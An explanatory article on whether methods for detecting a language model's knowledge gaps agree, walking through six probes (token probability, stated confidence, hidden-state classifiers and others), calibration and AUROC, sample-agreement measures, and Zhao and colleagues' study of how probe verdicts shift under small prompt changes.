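# Do Tests of What a Language Model Knows Agree? The Consistency of Methods for Detecting Knowledge Gaps

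## What it means to say that a language model does not know an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, even one on which it has no information. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have therefore built methods, called *probes*, that try to tell the two apart by estimating whether the model knows the answer. A question whose answer the model does not know, or is not sure of, is a *knowledge gap*. A probe *accepts* a question if it classifies the answer as known, and *rejects* the question if it classifies it as a gap, meaning that the model should abstain.

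Probes can give contradictory results on a single question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) includes a school physics question about whether the current in the wire connecting an LED lamp is less than, the same as, or more than the current in the lamp, with a fourth option that more information is needed. The model picks "the same", which is correct because the lamp and its wire form one loop. Three probes are then used to test whether the model knew this. One uses the probability the model gave to its answer, another prompts the model for a confidence figure, and another prompts it to say whether the answer is true or false. Two of the probes accept the answer and one rejects it.

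When probes disagree about whether a model knows an answer, which one is wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure, and researchers do not agree on this.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Given some text, the *prompt*, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, the *parameters*, until these probabilities fit a huge body of writing, and the model learns many facts in the process. Early tests of what models had learned relied on these predictions. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey by Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers gave a model "The capital of France is" followed by a blank and checked whether it filled in "Paris".

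To write a longer answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_T$ of its $T$ tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.45. Multiplying more probabilities makes long answers score lower, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.67 here. Confidence computed from these probabilities is called *token confidence*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it is the only confidence signal that is built into a model. Someone has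 to elicit or interpret any other signal, such as a percentage the model states when asked.

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable next token. *Sampling* picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most probable. When training has covered a fact well, most of the probability is on one continuation. Otherwise the probability is spread more evenly, and *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) explains that sampling from a flat distribution gives different answers on different tries.

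Zhao and colleagues took multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark, from two widely used tests. MMLU covers knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday scenes by asking for the most plausible continuation. In an example that Zhao and colleagues wrote in the HellaSwag format, the lights go out in a storm. The right choice is that the people lit some candles, and one wrong choice is that they went swimming in the river. Each question has four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

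### Three readings of a gap

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes three interpretations of when a model should abstain from answering. Under the data interpretation, it should abstain when the knowledge was missing from its training data or came from unreliable sources. Under the modelling interpretation, it should abstain when its parameters do not encode the knowledge and the model cannot infer it. Under the usage interpretation, it should abstain when its answer would be wrong.

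One of these three descriptions can easily be true of a model while another is false. An invented example is the question "In what year did the lighthouse at Port Ellery switch to electric light?" The options are 1889, 1894, 1901 and 1907, and the right one is 1901.

| What happened | Data reading | Modelling reading | Usage reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text never mentioned the lighthouse, and the model hits on 1901 by luck | gap | gap | no gap |
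| The model can complete the original article's sentence with 1901, but picks 1894 when asked the question | no gap | no gap | gap |
| One article gave the date, training left no usable trace of it, and the model picks 1894 | no gap | gap | gap |
| No text gave the date, but several put the switch ten years after the harbour opened in 1891, and the model works it out | gap | no gap | no gap |

Feng and colleagues choose the usage reading, reasoning that people deal with a model's output and never with its parameters or training data. They ask the model each question once, with greedy decoding, and check its answer against the key. If the answer is right, they count the model as "knowing" it. Otherwise, they say the model should have abstained.

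Much of the field does something similar. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes knowledge that a model holds in its parameters from knowledge that its outputs demonstrate, and finds that most detection methods test for the second. Convenience is surely part of the reason, since anyone with an answer key can mark outputs, while companies keep the parameters and training data of many leading models private. Even with full access to the parameters, it is an open question whether existing techniques can reliably find a stored fact in them.

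The most obvious problem with the usage reading is luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 400. About 100 of the guesses will be right. A perfect detector of guessing would reject all 400 guesses, while a perfect detector of wrong answers would reject only about 300. The two would disagree on the lucky guesses even though each identified its own target correctly. A study that marks by the answer key would count those lucky guesses as errors by the first detector.

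In the LED lamp example, the model's answer, "the same", was correct, so the one probe of the three that rejected it was wrong according to the answer key. But Zhao and colleagues also count answers the model is unsure of as gaps. If the model chose "the same" by chance, that probe was the only one to detect a gap. The answer key cannot show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

The second row of the table shows the opposite error, counting a stored fact as missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts the model never stored, the empty shelves, from stored facts it cannot retrieve, the lost keys. By the paper's definitions, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting close to the text where the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all of a set of differently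 worded questions about it, some running from subject to object and some in reverse. Calderon and colleagues find that leading models encode nearly everything in their test but still miss many of the questions. The distinction makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but it matters a lot to someone deciding what to fix, because an empty shelf calls for more training data or a bigger model, while a lost key calls for better ways of using what the model has already stored.

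A wrong answer can also come from two different states. A model that spreads its answers over all four lighthouse dates has no information, while one that answers 1894 every time has learned something false. *KScope* (2025) calls these "absent" and "consistent wrong" knowledge, and has three further categories for models that answer correctly every time or waver among some of the options. Under the usage reading, both models simply count as wrong. A probe for hesitation has a fair chance of catching the first model but will probably miss the second.

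Researchers also disagree about how much one answer can prove. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object to relying on one answer because the output varies with the wording of the question and the method of picking tokens, and because a model may write a wrong answer while giving a higher probability to a right one. They instead score a set of candidate answers and measure knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) still relies on the model's answers, but varies the wording of the question and counts a fact as known if at least one wording produces the right answer. Under that rule, a model that gives the right date for the lighthouse for three of four wordings of the question knows the date. It does not know the date under the rule of Calderon and colleagues,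 and under the usage reading the result depends on which wording the experimenter used.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that no consensus on a practical definition has emerged, and settles for a behavioural one of its own. The usage reading seems a sensible choice for deciding whether to show somebody an answer. It is a poor basis for claims about what a model has stored, though studies that use it sometimes make such claims.

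### From a score to a verdict

Some probes return accept or reject directly. Others produce a number, and then somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the cut-off below which the probe rejects. Feng and colleagues choose it on a held-out set of questions with known answers. They take the value $p^*$ that makes the fewest mistakes, counting right answers that fall below the cut-off and wrong answers that reach it:

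$$p^* = \arg\min_{p'} \left[ \sum_{\text{right}} \mathbb{1}\big(p(a) < p'\big) + \sum_{\text{wrong}} \mathbb{1}\big(p(a) \geq p'\big) \right]$$

Here $p(a)$ is the confidence score of answer $a$, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Six are right, with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94. Four are wrong, with scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all ten, so it is useless here, even though it looks like a natural choice. A threshold of 0.94 makes one mistake, accepting the wrong answer at 0.95. A threshold of 0.96 also makes one mistake, rejecting the right answer at 0.94. The two are equally good by the rule above, but the *rejection rate*, the share of questions on which the probe reports a gap, is 30% with the first and 50% with the second. The same scores can therefore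 yield different verdicts even when the probe, the model and the prompt stay the same.

There are two separate things to ask of such a score. *Calibration* is about whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean: among answers given with 95% confidence, about 95% should be right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

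$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

With ten bins of equal width, all ten answers above fall into the top one. Their average confidence is 0.954 and their accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is about 0.35, which is dreadful. (The figure depends on how one draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice.)

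The other property is *discrimination*, meaning how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in all but one, where the wrong answer scores 0.95 and the right one 0.94. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96, so the score is excellent at ranking even though it is badly calibrated.

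A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If each of the ten answers gets a confidence of 0.6, calibration is perfect, because 60% of them are right. But the score doesn't show which ones are right, and any threshold must accept all ten or reject all ten. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a constant score like this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that good calibration is not enough to eliminate errors.

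For a probe with a fitted threshold, only discrimination matters. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, and refitting the threshold restores the same verdicts. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability or sets the threshold at 0.5 without fitting it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same mismatch as in the ten-answer example, strong discrimination with high ECE, in real models from several families.

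An AUROC of 0.96 is higher than usual, however. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that values clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. With AUROCs in this range, any threshold will misclassify many questions.

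The verdicts matter because a system may respond to a rejection by declining to answer or looking the answer up. Feng and colleagues built a pipeline that fetches a document only after a first rejection, tries again, and abstains if the probe rejects the second attempt. This cut the error rate by up to 56.6% in their tests. If a probe accepts a wrong answer, the user sees a confident mistake, and if it rejects a right one, the system withholds a good answer or runs an unnecessary search. In the LED lamp example, two of the three probes would have accepted the right answer and the third would have rejected it.

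## How the main probes reach a verdict

Zhao and colleagues compare six probes, including the three that gave different verdicts on the LED lamp. All six start with a multiple-choice question with lettered options and end with a verdict of accept or reject, but they have little else in common.

The six also appear in a list of eleven methods that Feng and colleagues took from earlier work and sorted into four families. Calibration methods compute a confidence score and compare it with a threshold. Training methods learn from questions the model has already got right or wrong. Prompting methods ask the model a further question. Consistency methods repeat the question or add something to it, and check whether the answer holds up. (Feng and colleagues add a fifth family of their own, in which several models review or challenge an answer.)

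They also measured how often each family gave the correct verdict, accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. On average across three models and four datasets, calibration methods were correct 59.5% of the time, training methods 57.6%, consistency methods 55.3% and prompting methods 47.5%. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. No family came close to being reliable, though the models are years out of date and newer ones may well do better.

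### Two scores and their cut-offs

The simplest probe is the one Zhao and colleagues call TokProb. The prompt contains the question and its options, followed by "Choose one answer from the above choices", and stops where the answer should begin. The score is the probability the model gives to the letter it picks.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that in the large models they tested at Anthropic, the probabilities of lettered options matched how often those options were right. The letters matter because each is a single token with no synonyms. A model that has to write out its answer may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and then neither probability shows how confident it is that the answer is Washington.

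The score measures a preference among the options offered. A model can give a high probability to lighting candles in a storm because the alternative, swimming in the river, is absurd, even if it has learned little about what people do in a power cut. TokProb assumes that a strong preference amounts to knowledge.

Developers usually train chat models on human ratings of their replies, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and this tends to put too much probability on the top answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that they could largely correct this with *temperature scaling*, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With their value of $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.57, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration, but it makes very little difference to a probe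 that fits its own threshold. When Feng and colleagues tried it on MMLU with Mistral-7B, a small open model, the share of correct verdicts went from 60.8% to 60.1%.

AskCal, short for "ask for calibration", asks the model to state its confidence in its own answer. The model first picks an option. A second prompt then says "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" and asks for only a number between 0 and 1. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Just Ask for Calibration* to get confidence scores from chat models whose developers did not reveal token probabilities. For comparison, they estimated those probabilities by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than this estimate.

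That result came mostly from prompts other than AskCal's. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.256 for the sampled share, 0.234 when the model gave its answer and probability together, and 0.065 when it had to offer four guesses with a probability for each. AskCal's procedure, which asks for one guess and then for its probability in a second round, had an error of 0.340. A fitted threshold can compensate if the probabilities are just consistently too high, but the better results from the other prompts are not evidence that AskCal is well calibrated.

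AskCal also assumes that the confidence score the model writes depends on what it knows. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training. A model that has learned to sound helpful might write 0.9 after almost every answer.

The threshold rule of Feng and colleagues turns both scores into verdicts by using the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on held-out questions. The example below applies the rule to six invented questions.

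| Held-out question | Model's answer | Token confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| 2 | right | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| 4 | right | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 5 | right | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.41 | 0.8 |

For TokProb, a cut-off of 0.4 makes two mistakes because it accepts every answer, including the two wrong ones. A cut-off of 0.5 makes only one mistake, accepting question 3. At 0.7, the probe still accepts question 3 and also wrongly rejects question 5. At 0.9, it correctly rejects question 3 but wrongly rejects questions 4 and 5. The best of these cut-offs is therefore 0.5, but any value above 0.41 and up to 0.66 does equally well, so a new question that scores 0.6 could be accepted or rejected depending on which value is used.

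The stated figures offer fewer choices of threshold. The model wrote only 0.8 and 0.9, so a threshold can accept everything (two mistakes), accept only the 0.9s (one mistake) or reject everything (four mistakes). The rule picks 0.9, and from then on AskCal rejects every answer the model rates at 0.8 because of one wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 held-out questions from each dataset, which is much safer, though some of their fitted thresholds were still as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01.

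### A classifier on hidden states

A language model is a stack of layers. At each token, every layer takes in a long list of numbers and produces another, called a *hidden state*. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final layer's hidden state. The Embedding probe trains a small classifier to predict from hidden states whether the model will answer correctly.

In the version of Feng and colleagues, the model reads the question and the experimenter extracts a hidden state $\mathbf{e}_q$. The classifier has one set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ for each verdict $\ell$, accept or reject, and computes

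$$p(\ell \mid q) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{e}_q + b_\ell)}{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_q + b_{\text{acc}}) + \exp(\mathbf{w}_{\text{rej}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_q + b_{\text{rej}})}$$

The probe returns the verdict with the higher probability, so nobody has to choose a separate cut-off. Its weights come from training on held-out questions, each labelled by whether the model answered correctly.

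Feng and Zhao both trace this probe to two papers on other problems. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tried to tell true statements from false ones. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later test of their method, they fed statements to two 32-layer models and trained a small neural network on the activity in one layer at a time, trying five layers between the 16th and the last. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on a sixth to check that it had not just learned about particular subjects.

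In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question about it, then tested whether a model's hidden states could be used to detect that the passage did not contain the answer. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. This does not test recall of facts, because a question counts as unanswerable if the answer is missing from the passage, even when the model knows it from training.

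Hidden-state classifiers share a method but can predict different things: whether a statement is true, whether a passage contains an answer, or whether the model is about to answer a question correctly. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses the Azaria–Mitchell classifier, but adapts it to multiple choice by joining the question to each of the four options, scoring each combination, and choosing the option with the highest score. This setup picks an answer, whereas Embedding only evaluates the model's own answer.

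Feng and colleagues' version of Embedding takes only the question as input, encoded as $\mathbf{e}_q$. It may therefore learn which kinds of question are hard, and reject a question on maritime history because the model did badly on others like it. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same worry about a similar predictor, P(IK), for "I know". They trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question, using labels from 30 sampled answers per question. When they compared two models with different training data, each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's, though the effect was small, so the predictor had learned more than general difficulty.

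Embedding needs labelled questions, as TokProb and AskCal do. It is the only one of the six probes that also needs access to the model's hidden states, so Feng and colleagues could not run it on ChatGPT.

### Two follow-up questions and a fifth option

SelfRef, short for "self-reflect", begins like AskCal, with the model picking an option. A second prompt then continues "The above answer is: A. True B. False". If the model picks B, the probe rejects. SelfRef needs no labelled data or threshold.

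The idea comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who used it differently. They read off the probability that the model gave to "True", and so had a score where SelfRef has only a letter. They also got good results mainly after putting worked examples in the prompt, or showing the model several of its own sampled answers to the same question before asking about one of them. Without such help the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. SelfRef in its basic form uses no such help, and 50% is exactly where its verdict flips. A score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both come out as accept, and the first needs only a nudge to become a reject. (The letters may add some noise too. A model that has just chosen option B from four now has to choose between A and B again, with new meanings.)

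SelfRef has a model judge whether an answer is correct. Despite the method's name, this is a question about the world rather than introspection, because a language model typically has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text somebody else supplied, as Kadavath and colleagues point out. The method assumes that a model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this in larger models, but also that models tend to judge their own answers plausible.

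MoreInfo prompts the model with "Do you need more information to answer this question? (Yes or No)" and rejects if the model answers yes. Feng and colleagues took the method from work on when a model should fetch outside documents. They put the prompt directly after the question, while Zhao and colleagues put it after the model's answer. The placement matters because a model that has already chosen an option may be more likely to say it needs no more information. Neither version uses labelled data.

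A model may also answer "yes" because the question is ambiguous. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He et al., 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen held it after that. A model that knew both facts could reasonably ask for more information, and MoreInfo would wrongly record a knowledge gap.

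NOTA is the only one of the six probes that changes the question. It adds a fifth option, "None of the above", and rejects if the model chooses it. Feng and colleagues class it as a consistency method, reasoning that a model with a firm answer should keep to it when the new option appears. Again, it needs no training or threshold.

Kadavath and colleagues had tried a method similar to NOTA, which adds "none of the above" to a complete list of options, so that it is never correct. They instead replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that it was sometimes correct. Accuracy fell sharply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, avoided the option, and including 20 worked examples in the prompt did not fix this.

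NOTA is a rather odd test of ignorance, because "none of the above" means that all the listed answers are wrong. A model with no information about the Port Ellery lighthouse has no grounds for ruling out all four dates, and might as well guess one of them. The probe works only if the model treats the option as a way of declining to answer. An acceptance is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows only that the model chose a listed answer when "none of the above" was a fifth option, and the model may choose a different answer from the original four.

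### One question through all six

Suppose the lighthouse question has 1889, 1894, 1901 and 1907 as options A to D, and the model picks C, 1901. The thresholds are 0.5 for TokProb and 0.9 for AskCal, from the six held-out questions above. All the model's responses here are invented.

| Probe | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TokProb | C has a probability of 0.62 | accept |
| AskCal | the model writes 0.8 | reject |
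| Embedding | the classifier gives "reject" a probability of 0.7 | reject |
| SelfRef | the model picks "True", with a probability of 0.53 | accept |
| MoreInfo | the model writes "No" | accept |
| NOTA | the model picks C again, with a probability of 0.44 | accept |

Four probes accept and two reject, though all of them are working properly. The model clearly prefers 1901 to the other dates, which is all that TokProb measures. It rates its answer at 0.8, and the only held-out answer with that rating was wrong. The question also resembles others that the model got wrong. These facts are compatible, and they seem to conflict only when we treat each one as a verdict on whether the model "knows" the date.

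The four-to-two score is also fragile. The held-out questions allowed any TokProb threshold above 0.41 and up to 0.66. A threshold of 0.65 would have changed TokProb's verdict to a rejection and tied the score. If SelfRef's 0.53 had also shifted slightly, the majority would have been for rejection.

Some of the disagreement comes from the use of labelled data. TokProb, AskCal and Embedding all learn from an answer key, so they are fitted to the usage reading, on which a gap is a question the model gets wrong. SelfRef, MoreInfo and NOTA use no answer key. Their verdicts depend on how the model responds to the words "true", "need" and "none", without any adjustment to match its actual mistakes. The two groups are therefore unlikely to reject the same number of questions, and even less likely to reject the same ones.

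### Agreement among repeated answers

None of the six probes asks the same question twice. Many other studies do, because a model that is guessing should give different answers on different tries. Feng and colleagues include such a method among their eleven. The model answers a question $k$ times, five by default, and writes out its reasoning before each answer. The probe then counts the votes for the most common answer:

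$$\text{plu} = \max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a)$$

It rejects the answer if this count, the *plurality*, is below $\tau^* \cdot k$, where $\tau^*$ is a threshold fitted on held-out questions. If five tries at the lighthouse question give 1901, 1901, 1894, 1901 and 1907, the plurality is 3. The probe accepts the answer at a threshold of 0.6, since $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, and rejects it at 0.7. The score is coarse because when five votes are split among four options, some option must get at least two, so the plurality can only be 2, 3, 4 or 5.

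This probe differs from TokProb because the model writes out its reasoning. If the model gave only a letter each time, the share of votes for C would estimate the probability that TokProb reads directly, adjusted for the sampling temperature. With reasoning, the model can reach the same date in different ways or make mistakes along the way, and the votes reflect that too.

Plurality ignores how the losing votes are spread. *Entropy*, the standard measure of spread, takes them into account. Nan and colleagues sample $N$ answers, compute the share $P(v_k)$ of each distinct answer $v_k$, and calculate

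$$U(Q) = -\sum_{k} P(v_k) \log P(v_k)$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they become more varied. With base-2 logarithms, the five lighthouse votes give an entropy of 1.37. If the two dissenting votes had both gone to 1894, the leading answer would still have had three votes, but the entropy would have been 0.97. Nan and colleagues draw ten answers and treat a question as highly uncertain if the entropy is above 0.89. With base-2 logarithms, a seven-to-three split falls just below that threshold, at 0.88, and a six-to-four split is above it.

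Counting answers is easy when they are letters or dates. Free text is harder, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings with one meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sorting the answers into groups before measuring their spread. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a specialised program decides. If a model gives those three answers and then "Lyon", the entropy over strings is 2, the highest possible for four answers. Over meanings it is 0.81. (That is the simpler version of *semantic entropy*, which only counts answers. The full version also uses the probabilities the model gave them.)

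The score needs no labelled data, but someone has to choose a cut-off before it can be used to accept or reject answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, its average AUROC was 0.79, against roughly 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for the probability of "True". Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question, so the method needs much more computation than a single follow-up prompt. The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so a correct answer was scored as uncertain.

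Sampling also has the advantage of working on any model that returns text. Wang and Zhang note that many leading commercial models don't expose their token probabilities or hidden states, which rules out TokProb and Embedding. They tested 24 methods that use only a model's visible output, including several kinds of stated confidence and sample agreement, and none consistently performed best. Nan and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for sample agreement over both stated and token confidence, but they tested far fewer methods and only two models.

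Agreement between answers cannot detect the error when a model gives the same wrong date on every try, because all the answers match and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only *confabulations*, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. A classifier trained on labelled mistakes could in principle catch repeated errors too, but semantic entropy outperformed such a classifier in their tests. They take this as a sign that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes.

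## One probe, slightly different prompts

A probe can also contradict itself. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the same LED lamp question, on which AskCal reverses its verdict when the answer options are shuffled. Shuffling changes neither the physics nor the model's parameters, so they argue that any knowledge gap should stay the same. *Same-probe consistency* is the extent to which a probe repeats its verdicts when the prompt changes but its meaning does not.

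### Four small changes

Zhao and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in May 2025 and published a revised version that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They ran the six probes on six open models: Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and four sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested the probes on 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, separate from the held-out ones.

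They then changed the test prompts in four ways. One change inserts extra spaces. Another puts a typo in the question by adding, deleting or swapping a letter in a random word. A third shuffles the options, always moving the right answer to a new position. The last puts a solved example, such as "What is 2+2?", before the question to show the model the format without teaching it anything. They made three random versions of each of the first three changes and used four examples for the last.

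The Llama and Mistral models sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At this setting, if one option has 55% of the probability and another has 45%, the model still picks the second about one time in eight. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice, so a small part of the inconsistency may be sampling noise.

### How to count repeated verdicts

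Let $A_1$ and $R_1$ be the sets of questions a probe accepts and rejects with the original prompt, and $A_2$ and $R_2$ the same sets with the changed prompt. Zhao and colleagues compute the *intersection over union* (IoU) for each verdict. This is the number of questions that get the verdict both times, divided by the number that get it at least once:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{rej}} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

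Their main measure of same-probe consistency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is always closer to the lower one:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{2 \times \text{IoU}_{\text{acc}} \times \text{IoU}_{\text{rej}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{acc}} + \text{IoU}_{\text{rej}}}$$

*Decision consistency* is the share of all questions that get the same verdict both times. Zhao and colleagues use it mainly to compare different probes. *Answer agreement* measures the model's consistency rather than the probe's. Of the questions the probe accepts both times, it is the share to which the model also gives the same answer.

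For TokProb on Mistral-7B and MMLU, the published averages before and after shuffling imply roughly these counts:

| | Accepted after shuffling | Rejected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted before | 652 | 116 |
| Rejected before | 136 | 96 |

TokProb accepted 904 questions at least once and 652 both times, so the acceptance IoU is 652/904, or 0.72. It rejected 348 at least once and 96 both times, so the rejection IoU is 0.28. The harmonic mean is $2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28 / (0.72 + 0.28) = 0.40$, which matches the abstract's "an agreement as low as 40%" after shuffling. The probe gave the same verdict on 748 of the 1,000 questions, a decision consistency of 0.75, so the 40% figure does not mean that it reversed itself on 60% of them.

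Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The difference is clearest for NOTA because it rejected only about 6% of the questions in the same test. It gave the same verdict both times on 93% of the questions, but it rejected only about 24 questions both times and 73 just once, so its rejection IoU is 0.25. Someone using NOTA to list Mistral's knowledge gaps would get two mostly different lists.

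### What the changes did

The harmonic means for Mistral-7B on MMLU are as follows.

| Probe | Extra spaces | Typo | Shuffled options | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokProb | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| AskCal | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Embedding | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| SelfRef | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MoreInfo | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| NOTA | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

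On MMLU, extra spaces, typos and shuffling gave scores from 0.27 to 0.86 across Mistral, the 8B Llama and OLMo. Extra spaces generally lowered scores the least and shuffling the most. Embedding still scored fairly well under shuffling on Mistral and the 8B Llama, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to patterns of meaning in the hidden states. That explanation doesn't fit OLMo, where Embedding scored only 0.36.

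The worked example had the most extreme effects. MoreInfo's example ends with the probe's own question, whether the model needs more information, and the answer "No". Without an example, Mistral asked for more information on 14% of the questions. With one, it did so on 1% or less. At most 10 rejections can then overlap with the original 140, which limits the rejection IoU to 0.07 before anyone looks at which questions they were. The reported value is 0.02, and the harmonic mean is 0.04. (The reported acceptance IoU of 0.79 is lower than these rejection rates allow, since at least 850 questions must have been accepted both times, so one of the published figures is off.)

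Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model was copying the "No", which seems right. If so, the example was not neutral, because it showed the model how to answer the probe. AskCal's example similarly ends with a stated probability of 1.0. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that even changing only the separator between worked examples can shift a model's accuracy by 30 points. The collapse of MoreInfo is good evidence that examples can ruin a probe, but weaker evidence that meaningless changes can.

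Scores also did not rise steadily with model size. Averaged over the four changes on MMLU, TokProb scored 0.59, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.75 on the 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B Llamas, and AskCal scored 0.25, 0.69, 0.42 and 0.53. NOTA scored 0.31 on the 1B model, peaked at 0.41 on the 3B, and scored 0.31 again on the 70B.

Some of this comes from the measure. On HellaSwag, AskCal accepted at least 99.9% of the 70B model's answers both before and after shuffling, so its verdicts hardly changed. Yet its harmonic mean is 0, the lowest possible, because no question was rejected both times. When a model makes fewer mistakes, a probe has fewer answers to reject, so the rejection IoU can fall even if the verdicts become steadier.

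### Thresholds that jump

Zhao and colleagues sometimes got extreme thresholds for TokProb and AskCal that were useless. A threshold of 0.98 rejected nearly every question, and one of 0.01 accepted them all.

The fitting rule can produce such values. Mistral gets about 37% of HellaSwag questions right. If its stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, the rule rejects everything, because that causes 37 mistakes per hundred questions, while accepting everything causes 63. AskCal rejected 99.4% of the original HellaSwag questions and accepted only six. After shuffling, it accepted around 200, and the harmonic mean was 0.05.

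Zhao and colleagues tried a safeguard. Whenever a threshold looked unreasonable (they give no criterion for this), they replaced it with 0.5. These are the results for AskCal on Mistral and HellaSwag:

| Change | Harmonic mean, before and after the fix | Decision consistency, before and after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 0.24 → 0.53 | 0.87 → 0.73 |
| Typo | 0.13 → 0.41 | 0.87 → 0.58 |
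| Shuffled options | 0.05 → 0.48 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| One example | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.93 → 0.80 |

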